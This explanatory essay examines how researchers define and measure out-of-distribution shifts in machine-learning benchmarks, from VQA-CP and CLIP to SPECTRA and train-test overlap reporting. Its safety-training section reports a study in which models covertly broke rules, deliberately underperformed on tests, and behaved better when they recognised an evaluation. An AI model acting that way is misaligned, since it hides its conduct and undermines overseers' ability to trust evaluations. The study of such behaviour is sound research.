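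Earlier work had tested such agents on goal positions absent from training. Moeini and colleagues object that this may require only interpolation. If the training goals lie on the black squares of a chessboard, a goal on a white square lies between training goals. They therefore place obstacles and goals mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in testing. The probability of an obstacle on a square at distance d from the centre is proportional to e^(−αd) in training and e^(αd) in testing.

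They prove that as α goes to infinity, the total variation between the two distributions goes to 1 and the KL divergence goes to infinity. From this they infer that the agent must generalise far outside the regions it observed in training. But the experiments used α = 0.5. The paper's main text uses unsquared distances, which at this α give a total variation of about 0.49 for the position of one obstacle, the same as for a brightness shift of 1.3 standard deviations. With this formula, about 72% of training obstacles and 23% of test obstacles lie within 3.2 squares of the centre. The proof uses squared distances, which would give a total variation of 0.999 at the same α. The size of the shift therefore depends on which formula the researchers' program used.

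The unit of comparison also matters. If the 25 obstacles are drawn independently, the total variation between whole layouts is above 0.99 even with ordinary distances, because small differences add up. Yet every square can hold an obstacle in both training and testing, so no test layout lies outside the training support. A given corner would contain an obstacle in about 8% of training layouts and 55% of test layouts. The agent has therefore probably met obstacles in the corners many times during training, though less often than in testing and with the other obstacles arranged differently.

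As α grows, all the training obstacles and the goal end up on the central square, where the agent starts, so no one could train an agent at the limit.

The experimental result doesn't depend on the proof. In the edge-heavy layouts, the agents collected more reward and hit fewer obstacles as they gained experience. We can accept this result and still doubt that the agents had to extrapolate. The total variation at α = 0.5 would have been more informative than its limit.

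### When the method's designers know the shift

A test can be far from the training data under almost any definition and still fail to measure generalisation. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues (2020) studied VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures. Its creators grouped the questions by their first few words and their answer, then put each group in either the training or the test set. If the answer to most questions that begin a certain way is "yes" in training, it tends to be "no" in testing, so a model that guesses from the wording without using the picture should do badly.

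However, researchers knew how the split worked, and many of their methods favoured answers that were rare in training, whether by design or by accident. Most also used the test set to choose settings, because the benchmark had no separate validation set.

To show how much this could matter, Teney and colleagues built a method that ignores the picture and picks an answer at random, with each answer's probability inversely proportional to its frequency in training. Suppose 90% of the training answers to some type of question are "yes" and 90% of the test answers are "no". The method then answers "no" 90% of the time and is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases.

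On the real benchmark, it got 83% of yes-or-no questions and 49% of number questions right. The best published results in the comparison were 73% and 31%. On ordinary held-out questions from the training distribution, its yes-or-no accuracy was only 55%, compared with 79% for a standard network. On questions with other kinds of answer, it got almost nothing right.

VQA-CP is OOD under the standard definition because its test distribution differs from its training distribution. But a claim about generalisation also assumes that the researchers did not know the shift when they designed the method, and measuring the distance between the datasets cannot verify this. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both in-distribution and OOD data, which would have exposed the random method immediately. Researchers had instead retrained their models on a more balanced dataset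 before checking in-distribution accuracy, which hid the problem.

### Accuracy on the line

Benchmarks can also be too mild for the claim they are meant to test. *Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Baek, Jiang and colleagues, describes a finding by Miller and colleagues that models' in-distribution accuracy has a strong linear correlation with their OOD accuracy on several OOD benchmarks. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, suggests that the way to make a model generalise is to improve its in-distribution accuracy.

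This result is puzzling if models rely on spurious correlations, which are associations that hold in the training data but not in general. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. A model that learns to recognise the background should become more accurate on similar photographs and less accurate on others.

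Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are at fault. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and show that accuracy on the line should not appear when these conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks do show it, so they are probably unsuitable for this purpose. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that to meet the condition, the spurious correlation has to be reversed or much weaker in the test data.

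An example shows why a mild shift isn't enough. Suppose one model ignores the background and is right 90% of the time. Another relies partly on the background and is right 98% of the time when the background is typical of the animal, but only 60% of the time when it isn't.

| Test pictures with a typical background | Accuracy of the model that ignores it | Accuracy of the model that uses it |
|---|---|---|
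| 95% (as in training) | 90% | 96% |
| 85% | 90% | 92% |
| 50% | 90% | 79% |
| 10% | 90% | 64% |

When 85% of the backgrounds are typical, the distribution has changed, so the test is OOD, but the model that relies on the background still does better. The other model does better only when that share falls below about 79%. We can derive this threshold, but it applies only to one claim about one pair of models.

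A benchmark that is misspecified for this purpose may still suit another. If a model will meet the same 85% in use, the model that uses the background is the better choice, and the benchmark correctly ranks it higher. The argument undermines the claim that strong benchmark results show freedom from spurious correlations, but not the claim that accurate models also tend to be accurate on the benchmark's OOD data.

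Averaging over a test set can also hide the effect. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets of widely used OOD test sets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Some of these subsets contained over half of the test set. Searching for such subsets risks circular selection, as with ImageNet-A, but the ones they found were semantically coherent, so they are less likely to be mere products of the search.

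*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark for spurious correlations can do poorly on another. It recommends choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand, which again requires some measure of similarity.

### Which claims survive a change of definition?

A claim still holds under a different definition of "OOD" if it describes what the researchers did and measured without relying on that word. The table shows how this criterion applies to some of the results above.

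| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out an element | Yes |
| ALIGNN generalises out-of-distribution to most elements | Only if leaving out an element is enough to make a test OOD |
| More training data made predictions for fluorine compounds worse | Yes |
| More training data doesn't help OOD generalisation | Only if tests inside the training region don't count |
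| FourCastNet can't forecast Category 5 cyclones after training without strong tropical storms | Yes |
| FourCastNet partly generalises to OOD cyclones | Only if novelty is judged by region |
| The reinforcement-learning agents adapt to layouts with most obstacles near the edge | Yes |
| The reinforcement-learning agents extrapolate | Not if extrapolation means leaving the training support |

Some tests are OOD under so many definitions that the choice hardly matters. *SURFACEBENCH* (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) evaluates methods that search for the formula of a three-dimensional surface. The methods fit their formulas to inputs between −5 and 5 on each axis, and the OOD test uses the bands from −10 to −5 and from 5 to 10. The test inputs lie outside the range, convex hull and support of the training data, by up to half the width of the training range, so the test clearly requires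 extrapolation. Methods that did well on the inner region often did much worse on the outer one, though one could dispute how far this result applies to other problems.

For models trained in two stages, the answer also depends on which data count as training data, as with CFQ. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* points out that improved benchmark results may come from stronger pre-training on web data rather than from better ways of adapting the network to a smaller dataset afterwards.

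The definition can also change how models rank, because it determines which tests enter the comparison. Across all the tests that left out an element, models with better in-distribution scores did better overall, and ALIGNN came first. But when the missing element was hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, the random forest was the best or second-best model, despite having the lowest in-distribution score on that database. So ALIGNN generalises best if every missing element counts as OOD, but the random forest arguably does if only the most distant ones count.

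## Why is the distance so rarely reported?

Researchers who have the inputs of both datasets can compute a proxy A-distance without any new labels, but they seldom do. No one seems to have counted how often they do.

In 2023, Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues classified over 700 experiments on generalisation in language processing for the GenBench review. They recorded each experiment's motivation, the type of generalisation it tested, the type and source of the data shift, and the stage of training or testing at which the shift occurred. They did not record the size of the shift, so the review can't show how often anyone measured it. They did include a category, "assumed shift", for experiments in which researchers presumed that the data differed without confirming it.

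Other surveys suggest why it would be hard to count the papers that report a distance. Yu and colleagues observe that researchers have given much less attention to OOD evaluation than to new algorithms. A random split is enough for an ordinary test, but for an OOD test someone has to decide how to create and characterise the shift. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, found no standard definitions of robustness and no unified metrics. Anyone counting the papers would first have to decide what qualifies as a distance.

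The closest thing to a count of how often distance is reported comes from language models, where several groups have checked how many developers disclose the overlap between training and test data. Few do, but overlap is a narrower measure than distance.

### Splits follow whatever the dataset records

Convenience is one reason researchers rarely report the distance. Yu and colleagues list ways that image datasets create a shift. Some change the style, the background or the camera's location, and others divide pictures by their source or by people's gender or race. One dataset for estimating wealth from images separates urban areas from rural ones. In most of these cases the dataset already contains the label, so a researcher can make the split without measuring anything.

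Such a label describes what changed but not by how much. Office-Home and PACS are both style shifts in this list, yet Ye and colleagues estimated a far larger diversity shift for PACS. They did so years after other researchers had made the splits. The distance can therefore still be measured when data is split by metadata, but splitting this way makes the measurement seem unnecessary.

Researchers in OOD detection often train a network on some of a dataset's classes and use the rest as unfamiliar inputs. They usually average results over three to five random splits, a number that Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) call arbitrary in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If 600 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are familiar, there are about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ possible splits. Some are presumably harder than others because the familiar and unfamiliar classes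 look alike, but an average over five splits doesn't show how similar the classes were.

Kirchheim and colleagues tested five detection methods on 1,000 random splits of each of several datasets. They repeatedly drew five results per method and noted which method had the best average. Three methods had a substantial chance of coming first. On one dataset and one measure, all five methods, including the simple baseline, each had a chance of over 15%. A distance for each split might explain part of this variation, but it couldn't explain all of it, because scores also varied widely within a single split when only the random seed changed.

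Developers can follow published guidance without reporting a distance. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for assessing AI systems from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) expect developers to justify and document the criterion they use to split their data. They set no minimum distance, which fits their view that quality criteria depend heavily on the application, so that software for screening job applications needs different requirements from software that inspects car bodies. A single minimum for both would be hard to defend, but guidance could still ask developers to report the distance. Without that requirement, a developer can justify a split just by writing that "the test data come from another factory".

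### What authors stand to lose

An author who proposes a new training method has little to gain from measuring the distance between training and test data. A small distance could weaken the paper by making the test look ordinary, while a large one would only confirm what readers had already assumed from the label "OOD".

This explanation is plausible, but no one appears to have shown that authors compute small distances and then leave them out. The best evidence is indirect and comes from companies that develop language models. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, tried to persuade developers to measure overlap using shared benchmarks and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the protocol did not spread. The researchers attributed this to a lack of incentives.

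*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) similarly suggests that major companies want to avoid very low rankings but have no incentive to be highly transparent. It identifies the reporting of overlap between training and test data as one of the weak points. The average company's score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the index had also changed some of its indicators and added companies.

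Authors do report figures that help their case. *SRPO* (2026), which proposes a way of training language models to reason, describes its score on DeepScaleR, a set of 1,200 competition problems, as its strongest OOD result. It adds that the problems have no overlap with the fine-tuning data, based on a check for shared runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words). Five other benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic problems to graduate-level science questions, also had no overlap, so the figure can't show that DeepScaleR is farther from the training data than any of them. The check did not cover the text the underlying model was trained on before fine-tuning.

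Incentives can't be the whole explanation either, because some authors do measure distance. Keysers and colleagues reported divergences for their splits of CFQ, Setinek and colleagues for SIMSHIFT, and Debray and colleagues for their samples of patients. All three groups were proposing a benchmark or a framework, so the measurement made their work more useful.

### When outsiders can't see the training data

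Most researchers can't measure the distance for a language model trained on a large part of the web. Until a few years ago, whoever designed a benchmark usually chose both the training set and the test set. Zhang and colleagues point out that model developers now choose the training data and often keep it private, while other people design the tests and often publish them. Neither group has a complete description of the split.

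Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers with published benchmark results as of September 2024. Nine developers gave the public enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data. Four of these had released their training data, and five had published their methods and results. Three of the nine provided information only after the researchers contacted them. For 20 of the other 21 there was no analysis, and for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the method was described in too little detail.

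*What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored the documentation of 41 language model releases and gave none of them credit for reporting overlap, although all 41 described the stages of their training. The fall from nine of 30 in the 2024 count is no evidence that disclosure has declined, because the 2026 study required overlap figures for every evaluation and the 2024 count did not. Meta's report on Llama 3.1, which gives figures for its main benchmarks but not for every evaluation, received credit in 2024 and a zero in 2026.

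Without overlap figures, readers can mistake memorisation for generalisation. OpenAI initially reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the website Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Others then found that GPT-4 solved all ten problems they tried from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. More recently, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which developers release as a starting point for further training, can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for these questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

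Even a complete set of overlap figures would not measure the distance between training and test data. Most developers search for shared strings of text, which detects copies but misses translations, summaries and paraphrases. The search can also flag harmless stock phrases, such as the standard wording of a law-school admission question. Developers also use different methods. OpenAI compared characters for GPT-4, while others compare tokens, so the figures for two models may not be comparable. An overlap of zero rules out exact copies, but the test questions could still be close variants of the training data or belong to a field the model has never encountered.

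Outsiders can look for traces of the test data in a model's behaviour, for example by changing the order of the questions. A model that has memorised a published benchmark should assign the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) applied this test to four models and three sets of questions about medical images. Two of the 12 combinations gave results significant at the 1% level, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance.

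Only one of the two held up. The other concerned PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. PathVQA groups questions by their source slide, so the published order is more predictable than a random one even for a model that has never seen the benchmark. The remaining ten combinations don't prove that the data was unfamiliar, since such methods can miss questions that occurred only a few times in training. A developer could also train a model not to reveal them.

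### How OODBench infers what it can't observe

*OODBench* tries to establish that its test is OOD for models whose training data is not public. It counts an object in a photograph as OOD if the object has little to do with the main scene or appears in an unusual form. An example would be a handbag at the edge of a picture of a football match.

To find such objects, they used CLIP and BLIP-2, two networks that score how well a text matches a picture. An object became a candidate if its score was below 0.05 or some other category scored higher. Candidates flagged by both networks formed the hard set. When asked whether an object was in the picture, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time on ordinary examples and 65% of the time on the hard set, where guessing would give 50%.

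To argue that these examples are OOD, the researchers started with open models. From 93 models, they kept 50 that had trained on COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs, and whose training data they could inspect. They applied their selection rules to COCO's training pictures and then searched the captions, dialogues and other text that accompanied each picture in a model's training data. If none of the text mentioned the flagged object, they counted the pair of picture and object as unseen. They classed the examples as OOD for a model if the upper confidence limit for the share of seen pairs was at most 5%.

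By this rule, the examples were OOD for 49 of the 50 models. With a limit of 2%, they were OOD for 27. The researchers infer from the first figure that the examples are OOD for at least 89% of comparable models, but this inference treats the 50 models as independent. The models come from 14 series, and 13 of the models are different sizes of InternVL2 or InternVL2.5. If each series counted once and the examples were OOD for 13 of the 14, the lower bound would be about 66%.

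The measure itself is a greater weakness. All 50 models had trained on COCO pictures. They lacked text that mentioned the handbag in this particular picture, but they had probably seen handbags in thousands of others. The researchers left out models that had not trained on COCO because those models would have zero overlap by construction. Under the 5% rule, any set of COCO pictures would be OOD for such a model, however ordinary the pictures were. The rule detects whether a particular pairing is new, but it doesn't measure how far that pairing lies from the rest of the training data.

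The benchmark uses COCO's validation pictures rather than its training pictures, so the researchers compared the flagged examples from both sets using maximum mean discrepancy. The upper confidence limit for the squared discrepancy was 4.21 × 10⁻⁴, just under their tolerance of 4.47 × 10⁻⁴, so they treated the two sets as equivalent. This supports applying the result to the benchmark. It also implies that the benchmark's COCO pictures closely resemble pictures the models had trained on, so a distance computed from the pictures alone might well be small. The overlap check did not cover the benchmark's street scenes, which come from two driving datasets.

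The researchers relied on performance for GPT-4o and Gemini, whose training data is private. Both models did worse on the OOD examples, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the data produced as large a drop. The researchers then compared the size of the drop with the average for two open models, InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B. They accepted a difference up to the size of the natural variation among the open models' results, and both closed models stayed within this limit on all five performance measures. GPT-4o's precision was close to the limit, with a confidence interval that reached 9.58 points when the limit was 9.62. This kind of limit is also easier to meet when the open models disagree more.

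Similar drops don't imply similar distances, because small or half-hidden objects are difficult for any model, even one trained on many of them. The selection was also circular, since the researchers chose examples that two other networks had scored poorly. The results are good evidence that current models tend to overlook incidental objects and that GPT-4o and Gemini share this weakness with open models, but they don't show how far the pictures are from those two models' training data.

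### Retraining CLIP on data that researchers can inspect

Some researchers have avoided the problem by training a substitute model on public data. CLIP, released in 2021, did unusually well on sketches, paintings and other pictures designed as OOD tests for networks trained on ImageNet photographs. But CLIP had trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, which might include many sketches. OpenAI had not released those pictures, so Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained their substitute on LAION, a public collection also gathered from the web.

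The 2023 paper *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* removed the pictures in LAION most similar to the test pictures, until LAION was no closer to each test than ImageNet is, and then trained CLIP again on the rest. CLIP's accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches in the training data could not explain most of its success.

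A year later, several of the same researchers reached a less favourable conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. This time they sorted LAION by style and trained CLIP only on natural photographs. They found that a significant part of CLIP's performance on drawings and other renditions came from having images in those styles in its training data, and they called its apparent OOD generalisation an illusion.

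The two results are compatible. Removing the nearest neighbours of each test picture leaves many less similar sketches in the training data, while removing the whole style leaves almost none. CLIP can perform well without near copies of the test pictures, but it benefits greatly from other pictures in the same style. Although both findings concern older models, they show that access to the training data lets researchers choose a definition of OOD and test its consequences, but doesn't settle whether a test is OOD.

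### Small models with fully known training data

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues went further in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained small language models from scratch on artificial puzzles, so they knew everything the models had seen. Each puzzle is a string of letters and a sequence of operations. One operation moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and another rotates the string. If each moves the letters by one place, ABLE becomes BCMF and then CMFB. The model must write out both the intermediate result and the answer.

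The researchers varied the task, the length and the format separately. The models solved every puzzle when the sequence of operations was familiar, almost none when both operations were familiar but the combination was new, and none when the sequence contained an unfamiliar operation. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on shorter and longer ones, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. The models also did worse when the researchers inserted, deleted or altered parts of the prompt. The researchers concluded that written step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that breaks down outside the training distribution.

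With this design, researchers don't have to infer whether a test is OOD, because they can list which letters, operations, combinations and lengths are new, much as Keysers and colleagues could with atoms and compounds. They can also change one of these while keeping the others constant, which no one can do with a model trained on the web.

Extending the conclusion to large models is harder. The main experiments used a network with four layers, which represented each token by only 32 numbers. It was trained on a handful of operations and no other text, which did little to encourage a general procedure for combining them. A large model's training data includes ciphers, code that manipulates strings, and written instructions for both. The same puzzle is much closer to that data, though outsiders can't tell how much closer. A large model could still fail for the same reason as the small one,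 but only evidence from large models could show that. The small-model experiments show that step-by-step reasoning can fail at a short distance from the training data when that data is narrow, but they can't be used to estimate the distance at which a large model will fail.

### Three degrees of held-out task

Researchers who fine-tune an existing model know the fine-tuning data, so they can at least measure the test data's distance from it. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measures this distance for language models trained to work out a general rule from a few solved examples before answering a new question. The paper takes its tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language and reasoning tests, and describes three levels of held-out data.

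For each level, they compared the abilities that the held-out and training tasks require, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of abilities on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten abilities that have eight in common would score 8/12, or 0.67. They also trained a small network on a model's accuracy on the in-distribution tasks, then used it to predict that model's accuracy on the held-out tasks.

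| Left out of training | Ability overlap | R² of predicted accuracy | Average error of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the test examples | not given | 0.91 | 3.1 points |
| 28 subtasks | 0.74 | 0.68 | 6.2 points |
| 19 tasks | 0.51 | 0.38 | 9.4 points |
| 7 whole categories | 0.29 | 0.15 | 12.8 points |

The ability scores are more informative than a single OOD label. None of the three levels shares a rule template with the training data, so the usual overlap check would give 0% for each. The ability scores differ between levels, and predictions of accuracy become less reliable as the scores fall. However, the scores depend on how finely researchers divide abilities, so a 0.51 here can't be compared with a 0.51 from another study.

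The paper is less clear about which level its main result belongs to. Training raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-4B, from 53% to 63% on the OOD test. The text describes this test as task-level, which would suggest an overlap of 0.51, but the list of tasks used for the main evaluation is labelled subtask-level, with an overlap of 0.74. If the label is right, the main result comes from the mildest of the three shifts.

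A later comparison covers five types of task labelled "OOD", but four of them, including elementary maths and Boolean expressions, are also on the paper's list of training subtasks. As with *SRPO*, all these figures describe the distance from the fine-tuning data. BIG-Bench has been public for years, so Qwen3-4B's training data may have included parts of it before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model.

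### Safety training

Developers can't train a model on every situation in which it might do harm, so claims about safety training often depend on OOD tests. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI made such a claim in 2024 about deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it responds. In one test, they trained a model on safety examples in plain English and checked whether it handled harmful requests in other languages or in encoded text. They didn't report a distance, but they specified what was missing from the safety examples. The test was OOD relative to those examples only, since a general language model's earlier training will have included other languages and encodings.

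*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The researchers trained models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding that they broke a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, and then measured how often the models took such actions in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%.

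Schoen and colleagues argue that anti-scheming training has to be tested "far" out-of-distribution. They describe their evaluations as OOD because the scenarios differ from those used in that training, but they report no distance between the two sets, so only their description supports the word "far". Researchers with access to the anti-scheming examples could have computed a distance, such as the proxy A-distance, though readers would still not know what else o3 was trained on.

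A distance between the scenarios' texts might also have missed their most important similarity. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and Schoen and colleagues showed experimentally that this awareness makes covert actions less frequent. Two scenarios with different tools, instructions and temptations can therefore be similar in a way that affects behaviour, because the model recognises both as tests. The fall from 13% to 0.4% is strong evidence about a wide range of test scenarios. Whether it carries over to situations the model takes to be real depends on a different shift, and the number and variety of environments don't measure the size of that shift.

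## Can a curve of performance against distance replace the threshold?

Researchers who control the split can make a series of splits, each with less similarity between training and test data than the last, and report how performance changes along the series. This way they don't have to settle on one distance. *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPECTRA, a procedure that does this for molecular data.

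### How SPECTRA builds the curve

The researcher first decides when two items count as similar. For proteins of many kinds, Ektefaie and colleagues link two sequences if they match at more than 30% of their aligned positions, which is close to the conventional cut-off for related proteins. Variants of a single protein match at almost every position, so for these the researchers link any two that share at least one mutation. Cross-split overlap is the share of test items linked to at least one training item.

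The program then goes through the items in random order. It keeps the first one, deletes each item linked to it with a probability called the spectral parameter, and moves on to the next item that is left. Finally, it splits the kept items into 80% for training and 20% for testing. With a parameter of 0, it deletes nothing and the result is an ordinary random split, while with a parameter of 1, no links remain, so the overlap is zero.

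Suppose a dataset has 1,000 proteins in 100 families of ten, and every protein is linked to the other nine in its family. With the parameter at 0, 800 proteins are used for training and 200 for testing, and almost every test protein has a relative in the training set. With the parameter at 1, only one protein per family remains, which leaves 80 for training and 20 for testing.

The researcher repeats this for 21 values of the parameter, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with three random seeds each, which means training and testing the model afresh on 63 splits. Plotting performance against the parameter gives the curve. The area under it is the average performance over all values of the parameter, and Ektefaie and colleagues propose it as a measure of how well a model generalises.

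### Established splits are single points

Ektefaie and colleagues used SPECTRA with 18 datasets and 19 models. They also measured the overlap in splits that other researchers had used, some of which are in the table.

| Task | Basis of the split | Cross-split overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising distantly related proteins | Protein family | 97% |
| Recognising distantly related proteins | Protein fold | 81% |
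| Recognising distantly related proteins | Protein superfamily | 71% |
| Predicting how molecules bind to proteins | Sequence similarity | 91% |
| Predicting how molecules bind to proteins | Date (the EquiBind split) | 76% |

The names of the splits are a poor guide to their distance. The fold split has more overlap than the superfamily split, even though a fold is a broader group, which would suggest a more distant split. The split based on sequence similarity also has more overlap than the one based on dates.

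Each of these splits is one point on a curve, and a model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which point is tested. Two older kinds of network, an LSTM and a convolutional network, were 50% less accurate on the superfamily split than on the family split. A paper that used only the family split would not have shown this drop.

The curves generally slope downwards, but more steeply for some models than for others. On random splits, logistic regression predicted whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the drug rifampicin with an AUC above 0.9, but at zero overlap it did no better than chance. A few common mutations cause most of the resistance, and a random split puts them in both the training and test data. Commercial tests for rifampicin resistance later turned out to misclassify many patients in some regions, where rarer mutations are more common. A convolutional network and two versions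 of ESM2, a protein language model, still had AUCs above 0.7 at zero overlap, so there was no distance at which every model failed.

Performance could also vary widely at a single value of the parameter. Near the low-overlap end, the convolutional network's AUC for rifampicin had a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.10 across splits. Most of the relevant mutations lie in one short stretch of a gene, and the network tended to do worse when the training and test mutations covered different parts of that stretch. The rule "shares at least one mutation" did not capture this difference.

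The area under the curve is hard to compare across datasets because the horizontal axis shows the spectral parameter instead of the overlap. A parameter of 0.475 corresponds to 71% overlap in the data on distantly related proteins but 52% in a dataset on protein structure. Two models with the same area on different datasets may therefore have been tested at very different distances from their training data.

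### Weighting the curve by expected use

The unweighted area under the curve also treats every part of the curve equally, however rarely such data will occur in practice. *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain* (Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) instead weights each distance by how common it is in the data on which someone plans to use the model.

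SPECTRA fixes the rule for similarity and varies the share of test items with a relative in training, while Fernández-Díaz and colleagues keep that share at zero and vary how similar two items have to be to count as relatives. They then take the molecules that the model will have to assess, find each one's similarity to its closest training molecule, and count how many fall into each range of similarity. Their metric, AU-GOOD, is the average performance along the curve, weighted by these counts.

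Here is an example with two models and three ranges of similarity to the training data.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at high similarity | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy at medium similarity | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy at low similarity | 55% | 75% |
| Average with equal weights | 77% | 80% |
| Average if 70% of items are high, 20% medium, 10% low | 88% | 83% |
| Average if 10% of items are high, 20% medium, 70% low | 64% | 77% |

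Model B looks better with equal weights, but Model A is better when high-similarity items are more than twice as common as low-similarity ones. Model A therefore suits a chemist who mostly works on variants of known drugs, while Model B suits one who searches for new kinds of molecule.

The weights had some effect in the researchers' own tests. They trained four kinds of model to predict whether a molecule causes mutations, intending them for use on a library of known drugs. A nearest-neighbour model was weak at low similarity but came second overall, because most of the drugs resembled the training molecules. However, the top four scores were all between 0.88 and 0.90. In a second test, with protein language models, the ranking was the same for proteins from humans, yeast, bacteria and a virus.

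AU-GOOD needs only inputs from the intended use, so a researcher can compute it for a new purpose without retraining. It assumes that new molecules are as hard to predict as test molecules with the same similarity to the training data. This assumption fails if the correct answers change, as when a hospital adopts stricter criteria for malignancy. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that no follow-up experiments have confirmed the method's advantages.

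### Is the decline gradual or sudden?

If performance fell suddenly at some distance, that distance would be a natural threshold. With a gradual decline, someone still has to choose the threshold by deciding how much loss is acceptable.

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026), performance declined smoothly on one set of drugs that make cells destroy a chosen protein. As the highest permitted similarity between training and test molecules dropped from 0.95 to 0.50, the AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.652. The paper measures similarity by the Tanimoto index, which is the Jaccard index applied to the molecules' structural features.

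In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to pictures. For each recording session, they picked a picture at random and sorted the others by distance from it, using features from an image-recognition network. The nearest 80% supplied the training data and an in-distribution test. Pictures between the 90th and 95th percentiles of distance formed a "near" OOD test, and those above the 95th formed a "far" one.

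The predictions were worse on the near test than on the in-distribution test, and worse still on the far test. But three levels are too few to distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden drop, and the researchers discarded the pictures between the 80th and 90th percentiles, where a sudden drop might have occurred. Across sessions and levels, performance had a rank correlation of −0.49 with the average distance from a test picture to its nearest training picture. This distance predicted performance better than MMD or a classifier-based distance, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

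In a test of language models on programming problems, the pattern depended on how the models learned. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, took 64 problems and made versions that shared less and less with the originals. They compared three ways of teaching a model the original problems: reinforcement learning, which rewards solutions that work; fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate reference solutions; and in-context learning, which puts a solved problem in the prompt. The table shows the share of problems solved. For reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, it uses versions of the model that solved about 60% of the original problems.

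| What the test problem shares with the original | Before teaching | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 26% | 60% | 61% | 65% |
| All but the programming language | 24% | 54% | 41% | 57% |
| The underlying task, in a new story | 29% | 38% | 31% | 63% |
| Only the type of algorithm | 24% | 33% | 19% | 17% |
| Nothing by design | 22% | 35% | 22% | 10% |

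With reinforcement learning, the advantage over the original model falls from 30 points to 9 when the story changes, but it never disappears, and it is 13 points at the last level. With in-context learning, the advantage stays large for three levels and then disappears, because the solved problem in the prompt no longer contains the method that the new one requires. This is a natural threshold, but only for in-context learning, and it would be hard to find from the wording of the problems. Text similarity to the original falls most when the story changes, from 1.00 to 0.51, but in-context learning does slightly better there. Its advantage disappears at the next level, where similarity falls by less, to 0.37.

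### A transition in the training data

The clearest sudden change comes from a simpler experiment on in-context learning. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained networks to work out a linear function from examples in their input. Ten weights define each function, so it can be pictured as a point on a ten-dimensional sphere. They drew the training functions from a cap around one pole, varied the cap's half-angle from 15° to 180°, and tested each network on functions from narrow bands at different angles from that pole.

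Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, the error was low everywhere, even on the opposite side of the sphere. With noisy examples, the transition came at about 135°. It was located by dividing the standard deviation of the error across test angles by the mean error. This ratio drops so steeply at the transition that the exact cut-off hardly matters.

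However, the transition depends on how varied the training functions are, not on how far the test functions are from them. A network trained on a 135° cap handles a function 40° beyond the cap's edge about as well as any other, but a network trained on a 60° cap does worse on such a function than on those inside the cap. A threshold on the distance from the training data would treat the two cases alike. The training functions must also cover most of the sphere before the transition occurs. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of the sphere. In three dimensions it contains 75%, and the transition was still at around 120°.

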